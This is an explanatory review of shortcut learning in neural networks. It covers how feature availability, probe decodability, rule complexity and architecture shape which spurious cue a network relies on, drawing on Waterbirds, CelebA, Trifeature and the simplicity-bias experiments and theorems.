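# Which shortcut a neural network learns: feature availability, decodability and the role of architecture

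## Shortcuts, predictivity and availability: the background

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to solve a task using a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. In the textbook case, a network learns to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Almost every waterbird in its training photographs appears over water, and almost every landbird over land. The network does well on new photographs of the same kind, but it often classifies a gull in front of a bamboo forest as a landbird.

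Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built this collection on purpose and called it Waterbirds. They cut birds out of an existing set of photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, and pasted each bird onto a picture of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds of each kind got the matching background. That gives four groups, 4,795 images in all:

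| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

The four group sizes in the table come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). That paper lists them against the wrong groups, so the table reassigns them to match the 95-to-5 split.

A *feature*, or cue, is any property of the input that a network could use to predict the label. The *core feature*, here the bird, defines the task and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. The background is a *shortcut feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Predictivity* is how often a feature, used alone, gives the correct label in the training data. The background's predictivity is 95 percent, since the table shows that bird and background match in 4,555 of 4,795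 images. The pixels alone do not determine which feature is core and which is the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran the task in reverse, with the background as the label, which makes the bird the shortcut.

Researchers usually test a trained network on held-out data, a random part of the dataset set aside before training. This data has the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, so a network that classified images by background alone would still score about 95 percent. Sagawa and colleagues instead balanced the backgrounds in their test set so that the rare groups were large enough to measure, then weighted the average accuracy back to the training mix. Their network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images it averaged 97.3 percent, but only 60.0 percent in its worst group. An ordinary held-out test would have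 reported roughly the same average without revealing the low accuracy in that group.

The other image dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the shortcut feature is gender, since only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. Average test accuracy was 94.8 percent, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent. The correlation was already present in the photographs, so researchers can't create more examples of the rare group by pasting images together, as they can with the bird dataset.

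Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They used the term for failures that others had described as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. They classify decision rules by how well they generalize. Many rules fit the training data, fewer also work on held-out data from the same source, and fewer still work when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that works on the held-out data but fails when conditions change.

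In the training images of their toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve the task by using shape, using location or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved. In Waterbirds, 5 percent of the images could in principle expose the shortcut to someone who knew to look at them separately. The toy example has no such images, because location and shape give the same answer on every image from the training distribution.

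### Why predictivity does not settle the choice

Location and shape predict the label equally well in those images, but networks show consistent preferences even between equally predictive features. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper, infers that nobody has grounds to expect a network to favour either one. This is correct about the data but wrong as a prediction of how networks behave.

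In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, where two of these features each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one of the two was always much easier to decode from the network than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture.

A network can even favour the less predictive of two features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour separates the two except for polar bears. A classifier that used shape would get nearly every animal right, but it would need a more complicated rule. On artificial data of this kind, their networks relied only on the simple feature, although it was less predictive.

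Something besides predictivity therefore affects which features a network uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call it *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract and use a feature, apart from how predictive that feature is. They also distinguish reliance on a shortcut from *shortcut bias*, which is reliance beyond that of a statistically optimal classifier. Even an optimal classifier may give a shortcut some weight, because the shortcut carries real evidence about the label.

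As it stands, availability is a placeholder. To say that a network used colour because colour was more available explains nothing if the only sign of availability is that the network used colour. The term needs a measure that does not depend on the network's final answers, and the later sections take up the rival candidates:

- how accurately a simple classifier can read the feature out of the untrained network
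- how simple a rule the feature needs
- how strong its signal is in the input
- how early in training the network learns it
- how many bits it takes to describe

These can disagree. A feature may cover most of an image and still need a complicated rule.

### Present or used

Some of these measures depend on a *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed as a general tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the network, feeds it images and records one layer's activations as a list of numbers *h* for each image. The researcher then fits weights *W* and offsets *b* so that softmax(*Wh* + *b*), a set of probabilities over the possible labels, is as close as possible to the true labels. These labels can differ from the ones the network learned, so a researcher can probe for colour in a network that learned to classify shape. The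 probe's accuracy on new images is the feature's *decodability*. A related term, *extractability*, refers to how few bits or examples a probe needs.

Keeping the probe linear matters because a probe measures how easily the label can be read from a layer, more than how much information about the label the layer holds. Although no layer can hold more information about the label than the layer before it, when Alain and Bengio probed a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the probe's error fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the deepest layer they list.

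High decodability shows that a feature is present in the activations. *Reliance* is how much the network's outputs depend on that feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found a wide gap between the two. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image, and it scored 38.4 percent in its worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94 percent, against 95.5 percent for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The first network had learned to tell the birds apart, but the background affected its output more than the bird did.

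That network was pretrained on ImageNet, which may be where it learned the features of birds. In a second experiment without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a picture of a coat or a dress, with the digit perfectly predicting the label during training. The trained network got 0 percent accuracy on its worst group, but a linear probe on its last convolutional layer still distinguished coats from dresses with high accuracy. When they replaced the clothing with cars and trucks, a core feature that is harder to learn, the probe did well only when the digit was less than 100 percent predictive.

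Information can also be decodable from a network without affecting its output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts squares and rectangles. They copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe decoded the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the patches containing objects, yet copying those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying flipped the answer. These results come from one network on one artificial task, but *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a similar failure for probes fitted by ordinary least squares, which can decode a quantity along a direction that the network does not use. Whether decodability before training predicts reliance after it is therefore an empirical question, and answering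 it requires measuring reliance separately.

Researchers usually test which cue a network relies on in one of three ways. The most direct is to set two cues against each other. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A standard network assigned a probability of 63.9 percent to "Indian elephant", and none of its top three answers was a cat. For a whole set of such pictures, the score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. The same test can use a background instead of a texture, as in a picture of a gull in a forest.

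Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the repainting spreads texture over the background as well as the object, and that the "texture" also carries colour and fragments of shape. They also object to the forced choice itself, because the cue that wins a conflict may be the more salient one rather than the one the network depends on in ordinary pictures. Unlike the objections to the repainting, which are specific to these images, this one applies to any conflict test.

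Randomising one feature avoids forcing the network to choose between features. Shah and colleagues replace that feature in each test input with a value drawn at random from the rest of the data and leave everything else unchanged, so the feature carries no information about the label. With two equally common classes, the network relies exclusively on that feature if randomising it lowers accuracy to 50 percent and randomising all the others leaves accuracy unchanged. Both results are needed, because the drop alone shows only that the feature matters.

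The method works well when a feature occupies its own part of the input, like the digit above the coat. Features in photographs are harder to separate, so Burgert and colleagues suppress them instead. They remove colour by converting to greyscale, break up shape by shuffling patches, and smooth away texture with a filter. By their metrics, the filter left about half of the texture and also removed a fifth of the shape, so a fall in accuracy when the filter is applied cannot be attributed to the loss of texture alone.

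The third method tests the network on every combination of features. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) train networks on a "diagonal" set, in which the features always vary together. With three colours and three shapes, a network might see only red squares, green ellipses and blue triangles. They then test it on all nine combinations and score its answers twice, once with colour as the correct label and once with shape. A network that relies only on colour gets 100 percent when scored on colour and 33.3 percent when scored on shape, because the two labels match in three of the nine combinations.

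This approach extends to any number of features and can reveal that one is missing. On a set of face photographs, Scimeca and colleagues found that age, gender and ethnicity together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal images, which suggests a further cue that nobody had labelled. Probes can also miss such cues because, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes, the researcher must name a property before looking for it.

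### Four architectures, one question

A network's *architecture* is the pattern of connections between its units, including which connections share weights. In a *fully connected* network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, so the architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. A *convolutional* network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. Most of the image classifiers above are convolutional, including the widely used ResNet family. A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal state with the same weights at each step. A *transformer* splits its input into pieces, such as words or image patches, and uses "attention" layers to compute how much each piece should draw on the others. Huang and Chang's counting network is a vision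 transformer, which is a transformer for images.

These networks may not pick the same shortcut when given the same data. In the stars and moons example, the network that learned location was fully connected, and Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this. Elsewhere in the same paper they write only that convolutions make location harder to use. The milder wording is safer, since many convolutional networks end in fully connected layers, which can still pick up position. The networks might still share other shortcuts, because some features, such as the overall colour of an image, need so little computation that any of the four could extract them easily.

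Whether different architectures learn the same shortcut from the same dataset determines how availability can be measured. If they do, a measure computed from the dataset alone could predict the shortcut. Otherwise, the measure must also depend on the network, as decodability in the untrained network does.

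## What can be read out of the untrained network

Before training, a network's weights are random but its architecture is fixed, and a probe can read some features out of its activations. Hermann and Lampinen tested whether, when several features predict the label, the ones that are easiest to read before training are the ones that dominate after it.

### Colour, shape and texture

The main image set, Trifeature, has 100,000 pictures of single objects, 100 for each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. The shape has a random position and tilt, and the texture has its own rotation. Each image in the second set, Navon, shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture.

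Hermann and Lampinen fitted linear probes to the upper layers of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet ends in fully connected layers. ResNet-50 is much deeper and has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The features in the probing images varied independently, so a probe could not use colour to predict shape.

In both untrained networks, probes decoded all three Trifeature properties well above the chance level of 14.3 percent. Colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture, and probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On Navon, where chance is 4.3 percent, probes on the same AlexNet layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent on ResNet-50.

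Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to classify one feature while the others varied at random. Training made the target feature more decodable, which they call *enhancement*, unless its decodability was already at the ceiling. It made the other features less decodable, though still decodable above chance, which they call *suppression*.

The main test used images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. Both AlexNet and ResNet-50 favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In AlexNet, training on the colour and shape pair made shape harder to decode than it had been under random weights, even though shape predicted every label.

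In another set of runs, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched it in 10 to 90 percent of images. The second feature's decodability generally stayed at or below its untrained level, rising slightly only at 90 percent.

To measure reliance as well as decodability, Hermann and Lampinen turned to a simpler task.

### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In the Binary Features task, each input is a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 carry an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carry a hard one, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear probe gives each input a score, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, and answers 1 when the score is positive. To read XOR, it would have to satisfy all four rows of this table:

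| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | XOR | Probe's score | Score must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *b* | negative |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *b* | positive |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* | positive |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* | negative |

Adding the two middle scores gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, which must be positive. Adding the first and last gives the same sum, which must be negative, so no weights can satisfy both conditions.

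A linear rule could still get three rows right, for instance by answering 1 whenever either bit is 1, but a probe fitted in the usual way does not learn such a rule. If the four rows are equally common, each bit is 1 as often when the answer is 1 as when it is 0, so the probe's training loss is lowest with all weights at zero, and it does no better than chance. XOR equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, and a hidden layer has to compute the product *x*₁*x*₂ because a linear probe cannot.

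Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 examples. Before training, a probe decoded the easy feature with about 75 percent accuracy and the XOR feature at chance, 50 percent. They fixed the XOR feature's predictivity at 0.9, varied the easy feature's from 0.5 to 1, and measured reliance on each feature by making the other unpredictive at test time.

The network relied on XOR when the easy feature had low predictivity, but by the time that predictivity reached 0.8, it relied more on the easy feature. This is a shortcut bias in the strict sense, because the two features err independently in this task and an optimal classifier would follow XOR, with its predictivity of 0.9, whenever they disagreed. The network could learn XOR from 256 examples, as it did when the easy feature was weak.

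XOR also became hard to decode once the network stopped using it. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, so the network was not storing the answer in a nonlinear form. Probes could still recover a single input bit from the XOR half with around 80 percent accuracy, so the network retained information about the individual bits but had not combined them into XOR.

### Why random weights carry information

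Each unit in a random layer computes a random weighted sum of its inputs. One such sum carries little information about the input, but a few hundred together roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein proved a version of this for deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015). Inputs that are close together tend to produce similar outputs, and inputs that are far apart stay distinguishable. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) questions the stronger claim that random weights are by themselves a good way to separate classes, but decodability requires only the weaker claim that distances are roughly preserved.

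Colour is plausibly the easiest feature to read out of an untrained network, because changing an object's colour shifts all its pixels in the same direction, and a random weighted sum passes that change along. Changing the object's shape alters different pixels depending on its position and tilt, so there is no fixed pattern for a probe to detect.

The architecture matters as well as the images. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) gives the accuracy of linear probes on untrained networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing scores 10 percent:

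| Untrained network | Type | Probe accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | | 39.0 |
| VGG11 | convolutional | 36.6 |
| VGG19 | convolutional, deeper | 30.8 |
| ResNet18 | convolutional, residual | 35.5 |
| ResNet50 | convolutional, residual, deeper | 19.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | transformer | 32.9 |
| ViT-Base | transformer, larger | 41.7 |

The photographs and labels are the same in every row, but accuracy varies by a factor of two. Most of these networks also give lower accuracy than the raw pixels. Random layers mostly pass on what was already easy to read out of the input, and they lose some of it.

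Architecture also affects what kind of function a random network computes. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks of many architectures random weights and measured the complexity of each network's function by how rapidly its output varied across the input space. Networks built from ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth. With tanh units, the functions became much more complex as the network got deeper or its weights larger. Residual connections and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, tended to make the functions simpler. A feature like XOR, whose value flips whenever any one relevant bit flips, should therefore be less likely to appear by chance in some architectures than in others.

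How well a feature such as colour can be decoded from an untrained network depends on the architecture as well as the feature, and also on the layer, the images and how the researcher fits the probe.

### How far the ordering predicts

The prediction held in every comparison Hermann and Lampinen made between perfectly predictive features, but they tested only two pairs, colour with shape and shape with texture. Guessing would get both right one time in four. The two architectures agreed, but both are convolutional and saw the same images, so the second architecture's results are only partly independent evidence.

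Ranking features by decodability also does not show how much more decodable a feature must be for the network to prefer it, or how much predictivity that advantage can outweigh. The Binary Features task provides one data point, in which the network preferred a feature with 75 percent decodability and 0.8 predictivity to one with 50 percent decodability and 0.9 predictivity. Colour's decodability score was perfect, so its true lead over shape cannot be determined. Colour also needs a simpler rule than shape and is quicker to learn, so these experiments cannot separate decodability from the other candidate measures.

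Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave each feature its own output, so the network had to learn all of them. In the basic experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other bits were 1. A probe read the easy feature from the untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy. After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs.

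They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50 percent for the easy feature and about 5 percent for the hard one. Part of the gap came from the order in which the network learned the features, since the gap narrowed when it learned the hard one first. Another part arose because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its representation over many directions. The gap closed when the 2024 experiments allowed for both effects.

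This imbalance can carry over to a new task. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained new classifiers on top of these representations, with a label that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were weakly predictive, the classifiers used them about equally, but when both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

One result in the same work does not fit the ordering. When convolutional networks without residual connections learned to report colour, texture and shape, colour accounted for the most variation. In ResNets, shape did, although colour was still learned fastest. With three objects per image and questions about how the objects were related, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape.

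This does not refute the 2020 finding, because variation is a different measure from decodability and the features were not competing for one label. The ResNet-50 in the earlier competition did favour colour. But the later finding means that how easily a feature is learned relative to others does not determine how strongly a trained network represents it, and that residual connections and the task can reverse the result.

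A probe can also fail to detect what training changed. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used probes to read the chemical properties of molecules from a network trained to assemble drug candidates. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every property, yet only the trained network could produce good molecules.

### Suppressed, or only outweighed?

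Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network that relies on a shortcut often retains much of the core feature, although it should retain little if training suppresses the features a network does not use. Their method, last-layer retraining, takes a network trained in the ordinary way, discards its final layer, freezes the rest, and fits a new linear layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. The new layer is in effect a linear probe for the core feature.

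Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 46.9 to 88.3 percent on CelebA. The lower layers had not changed, so the information needed for this improvement must already have been in their activations. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining the last layer changes how much each feature contributes to the answer but leaves the shortcut as decodable from those activations as before.

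The gain from retraining the last layer comes from examples that break the correlation. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement when the retraining set had the same group imbalance as the original training set.

Some of the conflict with Hermann and Lampinen is only apparent, because a suppressed feature is less decodable than before training but can still be decoded well above chance. The rest of the conflict depends largely on how strong the correlation is. Among the stacked images, Kirichenko and colleagues' probe failed only for cars and trucks with a perfectly predictive digit, and Hermann and Lampinen's paired features were also perfectly correlated.

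A calculation in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) helps explain why perfect correlation is special. It assumes that the core feature always gives the right label, that the shortcut agrees with the core feature in a fraction λ of examples, and that the network has already learned the shortcut and has the right confidence in it.

- In the fraction λ of examples where the shortcut is right, the network gives the correct label probability λ, which leaves an error of 1 − λ.
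- In the remaining 1 − λ of examples, it gives the correct label probability 1 − λ, which leaves an error of λ.

The average error left to drive further learning is 2λ(1 − λ). Without a useful shortcut it would be ½, so the training signal for the core feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.19 at λ = 0.95 and about 0.04 at λ = 0.99. At λ = 1 it is zero, so the network gets no training signal for the core feature. The calculation is idealised, since a real network can learn some of the core feature before it finishes learning the shortcut. That may be why Kirichenko and colleagues could still decode coats and dresses at perfect correlation.

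Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, and the networks eventually learned the core feature completely, even at λ = 0.99. The XOR network had only 256 examples. When the easy feature matched 80% of the labels, the network could have memorised the other 50 or so, which would have removed the pressure to compute XOR. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why the XOR feature disappeared even though the easy feature was far from perfect.

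Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learned the core feature and the shortcut. Last-layer retraining worked by reducing the weights on the shortcut group. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that the two groups were less clearly separated in a network trained on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data had a coloured patch next to them, and none of the malignant ones did. Some neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch instead when there was one. Because a new last layer can only keep or drop a whole neuron, it can't remove such a neuron's response to the patch while keeping its response to the lesion.

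Their evidence is a handful of activation maps, which they concede may be inaccurate. The original network also identified malignant lesions about equally well with a patch (65.0 percent) and without one (64.4 percent), so it may not have relied much on the patch for those images.

Retraining the last layer recovers much less when the shortcut is texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with scrambled textures, the share of shape-based answers in the cue-conflict test rose from 21.4 to 34.0 percent. Training the whole network on those pictures raised the share to 81.4 percent. Much of the preference for texture must therefore lie below the last layer.

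### Where in the network the shortcut sits

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They split four architectures into six blocks each and prepared a clean version of every dataset and a version with a shortcut. They trained some blocks on the clean version and the rest on the shortcut version, side by side, and compared error rates on clean test images. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so the results concern how shortcuts enter a network that already has useful features.

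When a shortcut was present in nearly every training image, between an eighth and a third of the extra error it caused remained when only the last layer learned from clean data. The lower blocks had lost some of the core feature, but most of the extra error came from how the last layer weighted its inputs. This agrees with the success of retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The network picks up the shortcut itself lower down. No single block accounts for all of it, and the blocks that contribute most vary. When the shortcut was a digit blended strongly into the corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the second and third blocks of a vision transformer contributed about 80 percent of the effect, while the fourth block of the convolutional VGG-11 contributed 72 percent. When the shortcut was gender in CelebA, the fifth block contributed about 60 percent in all four architectures. Across all the fine-tuned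 networks, the dataset explained 45.7 percent of the variation in where the shortcut was encoded, the architecture 26.3 percent and the choice of optimiser 3.3 percent.

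## How simple a rule the feature needs

The complexity of the rule a feature needs is how complicated a boundary a classifier must draw between the classes when it uses only that feature. Unlike decodability, this can be defined without reference to any particular network.

*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) reports an early experiment on this question. It used 30-by-30 black-and-white images from three classes, with two cues in each image. The low-level cue was the pattern of scattered pixels, which tended to fall evenly, towards the centre or towards the corner. The high-level cue was a combination of three small symbols, such as one plus sign and two crosses. After training on both cues, a fully connected network scored 96 percent on images with only the pattern and 33 percent (chance) on images with only the symbols.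 Leaving out a cue could itself lower the score, because it makes an image unlike any in training. But the network also scored about 76 percent on images with both cues when 23 percent of them had the wrong pattern, which is the score it would get by following the pattern alone.

The network could learn the symbols, since it reached 100 percent accuracy when trained on them alone. It needed about 849 passes through the data to do so, compared with 95 for the pattern. Wolnitza and Dellen defined complexity by this training time, so their measure of complexity is a measure of learning speed. They also found that the network stopped preferring the pattern and used both cues when 23 percent of the training images carried a wrong pattern.

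### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues proposed a definition of a feature's complexity that requires no training. It is the smallest number of straight pieces that the boundary of a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. If the feature is a single number, each piece is a cut-off on the number line.

They built their artificial data from such single numbers. In a *linear* feature, one class lies below zero and the other above. In a *k-slab* feature, the two classes alternate along the line in *k* separate bands. Their default settings give these ranges:

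| Feature | One class | Other class | Cut-offs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1 to −0.10 | 0.10 to 1 | 1 |
| 3-slab | within 0.27 of zero | 0.47 to 1 from zero | 2 |
| 5-slab | within 0.12 of zero, or 0.76 to 1 from zero | 0.32 to 0.56 from zero | 4 |
| 7-slab | within 0.06 of zero, or 0.57 to 0.69 from zero | 0.26 to 0.37 from zero, or 0.89 to 1 from zero | 6 |

On a 5-slab feature, changing the value from 0.44 to either 0 or 0.88 changes the class, so a classifier needs cut-offs at about ±0.22 and ±0.66.

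A linear probe on a slab feature does no better than chance, much as with XOR, because each class is symmetric about zero. Linear probes at the input therefore can't distinguish 5-slab from 7-slab features, but the piece count still ranks them. Counting pieces requires knowing the features and isolating them first, so nobody can do it for a rule that tells photographs of cars from photographs of trucks.

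### One simple feature against many complex ones

Shah and colleagues made two artificial datasets with 50 features each, and every feature predicts the label perfectly. LMS-5 has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features. MS-(5,7) has one 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features. A random rotation mixes the features before they reach the network. A third dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, stacks a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck. They treat the digit as the simple feature by judgement, without counting pieces.

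To measure how much the network relied on features, they scrambled them across test examples and computed the AUC, which measures how well the network's outputs rank one class above the other. The AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random ranking.

| Dataset | Networks | AUC, simple feature scrambled | AUC, all complex features scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | fully connected, convolutional, gated recurrent | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
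| MS-(5,7) | fully connected, convolutional, gated recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | four convolutional networks | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

A gated recurrent network learns how much of its internal state to overwrite at each step. Scrambling every complex feature left even the raw output scores of a fully connected network essentially unchanged, so those features did not add to its confidence either.

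The networks could learn the complex features when the simple one was absent. They reached 100 percent accuracy on the artificial data with the same number of examples, and the convolutional network GoogLeNet told cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy. When the simple feature was present, the networks relied on it even alongside 249 complex ones. Changing the activation function, the optimiser, the weight penalty or the choice of digits and objects made no difference.

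The agreement between architectures is weaker evidence than it looks. A random rotation removes the local structure that a convolution could exploit and the meaningful order that a recurrent network could use. The image networks were all convolutional, so they don't show whether other types of architecture would agree.

In LMS-5, the linear feature has a stronger signal as well as fewer pieces. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, its variance is about 0.37, compared with about 0.20 for a 5-slab feature. MS-(5,7) is a better test of the effect of piece count, because its 5-slab and 7-slab features have nearly the same variance and equally wide gaps between bands. The networks still used only the 5-slab feature.

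Shah and colleagues confirmed the result by searching for one small change that, added to any input, would flip the networks' answers. On LMS-5, 99.6 percent of this change fell on the linear feature, and essentially the same change worked against all three kinds of network.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

In the noisy version of the linear feature, 10 percent of examples fall between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of class. A cut-off does no better than chance on those examples, so the feature allows at most 95 percent accuracy. Shah and colleagues combined it with 49 seven-slab features, each of which allows 100 percent accuracy.

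Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units were trained on 40,000 examples. The results for each size come from the best of 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Test accuracy was between 94.0 and 94.9 percent, and scrambling the linear feature cut it to 50 percent. With the linear feature removed, networks of the same sizes learned the slabs and scored about 100 percent.

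Accuracy on the training examples was between 98.4 and 99.9 percent, which is higher than the linear feature alone allows. The networks must have memorised many of the examples that the linear feature got wrong instead of learning the slabs, which would have classified them correctly. Memorisation cannot fully explain why the networks failed to learn the slabs, because under stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, they stopped memorising but still had 95 percent accuracy on both training and test data after 10 million updates.

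In another run, half of the examples fell in the uninformative range, so the linear feature alone allowed at most 75 percent accuracy. The networks still ignored the slabs, although Shah and colleagues had chosen a training set small enough to overfit. The pattern in Wolnitza and Dellen's images was about as predictive, at 77 percent, but their networks used the symbols. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one difference is that a noisy linear value is ambiguous, whereas a false pattern clearly indicates the wrong class.

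The evidence that networks rely on a simple feature over a more accurate one comes only from small fully connected networks. The work does not include the noisy test on convolutional or recurrent networks, or on photographs.

### Why the slab weights do not grow

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem for a simplified dataset. The label *y* is 1 or −1, and the first coordinate equals *y*. The second coordinate, a three-point slab, is 0 when *y* = −1, and 1 or −1 with equal probability when *y* = 1. The other *d* − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise.

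The network has one hidden layer of *k* ReLU units. The output weight *v* of each unit stays fixed at 1/√*k* or −1/√*k*, and gradient descent trains only the input weights, which start out random and very small. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)), which is zero once the score *f*(*x*) has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The theorem also requires on the order of *d*² examples or more, and a *d* that is large compared with √*k* log *k*. The proof follows the weights step by step:

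1. Since the weights are tiny, all scores start near zero. Every example then has a positive loss, and all of them pull on the weights with equal force.
2. The pull on a unit's linear weight is proportional to *y* times the first coordinate, averaged over the examples that activate the unit. This product is always 1, so the pulls add up. A step of size η changes the weight by about η*v*/2.
3. The pull on its slab weight is proportional to *y* times the second coordinate. This is 0 for the negative class, and 1 or −1 equally often for the positive class. The pulls cancel unless the unit already responds more to one side of the slab than to the other, and with tiny random weights that difference is negligible.
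4. After about 4/η steps the scores approach 1. The linear weights are then close to 2/√*k* in size, larger than the slab weights by a factor of at least order √*d*.

The network ends with almost no test error and a slab weight that has hardly moved. In this proof, the weight barely changes because the effects of the slab rule's two cut-offs cancel, leaving a single unit with no consistent direction in which to start. The theorem covers only this short first stretch of training, with the output weights frozen.

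### A few directions instead of named features

Counting pieces and scrambling features both require a researcher to name the features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, look instead for a few directions in the input space that determine the network's output. Let *P* be a projection that keeps a small number of directions, and *P*⊥ the projection onto everything else. A network has their form of simplicity bias if two conditions hold:

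- For any two inputs *x* and *x*′, the output on *Px* + *P*⊥*x*′ is about the same as the output on *x*.
- A new network that trains only on *P*⊥*x* still predicts the label well.

Without the requirement on the new network, ignoring pure noise would also count as a bias.

They proved that the bias arises for a broader class of data than the three-point slab. In this class, the features are independent of each other given the label, exactly one predicts the label perfectly through a linear rule, and at least one other does so through a more complicated rule. The proof assumes a network with a single hidden layer of infinite width that starts in the *rich* regime, where training moves the hidden units far enough to learn new features. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, every hidden unit ends up responding only to the linear feature.

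Shah and colleagues and Morwani and colleagues measure margin differently, which is why their results seem to conflict. Shah and colleagues use distance in the input space. By that measure, the biased network sacrifices margin, because a classifier that used all the features would keep its boundary farther from the data. Morwani and colleagues use the score a network achieves with a fixed total amount of weight. They prove that the biased network has the largest margin by this measure, since weight on the linear feature raises the score more than the same weight on a slab.

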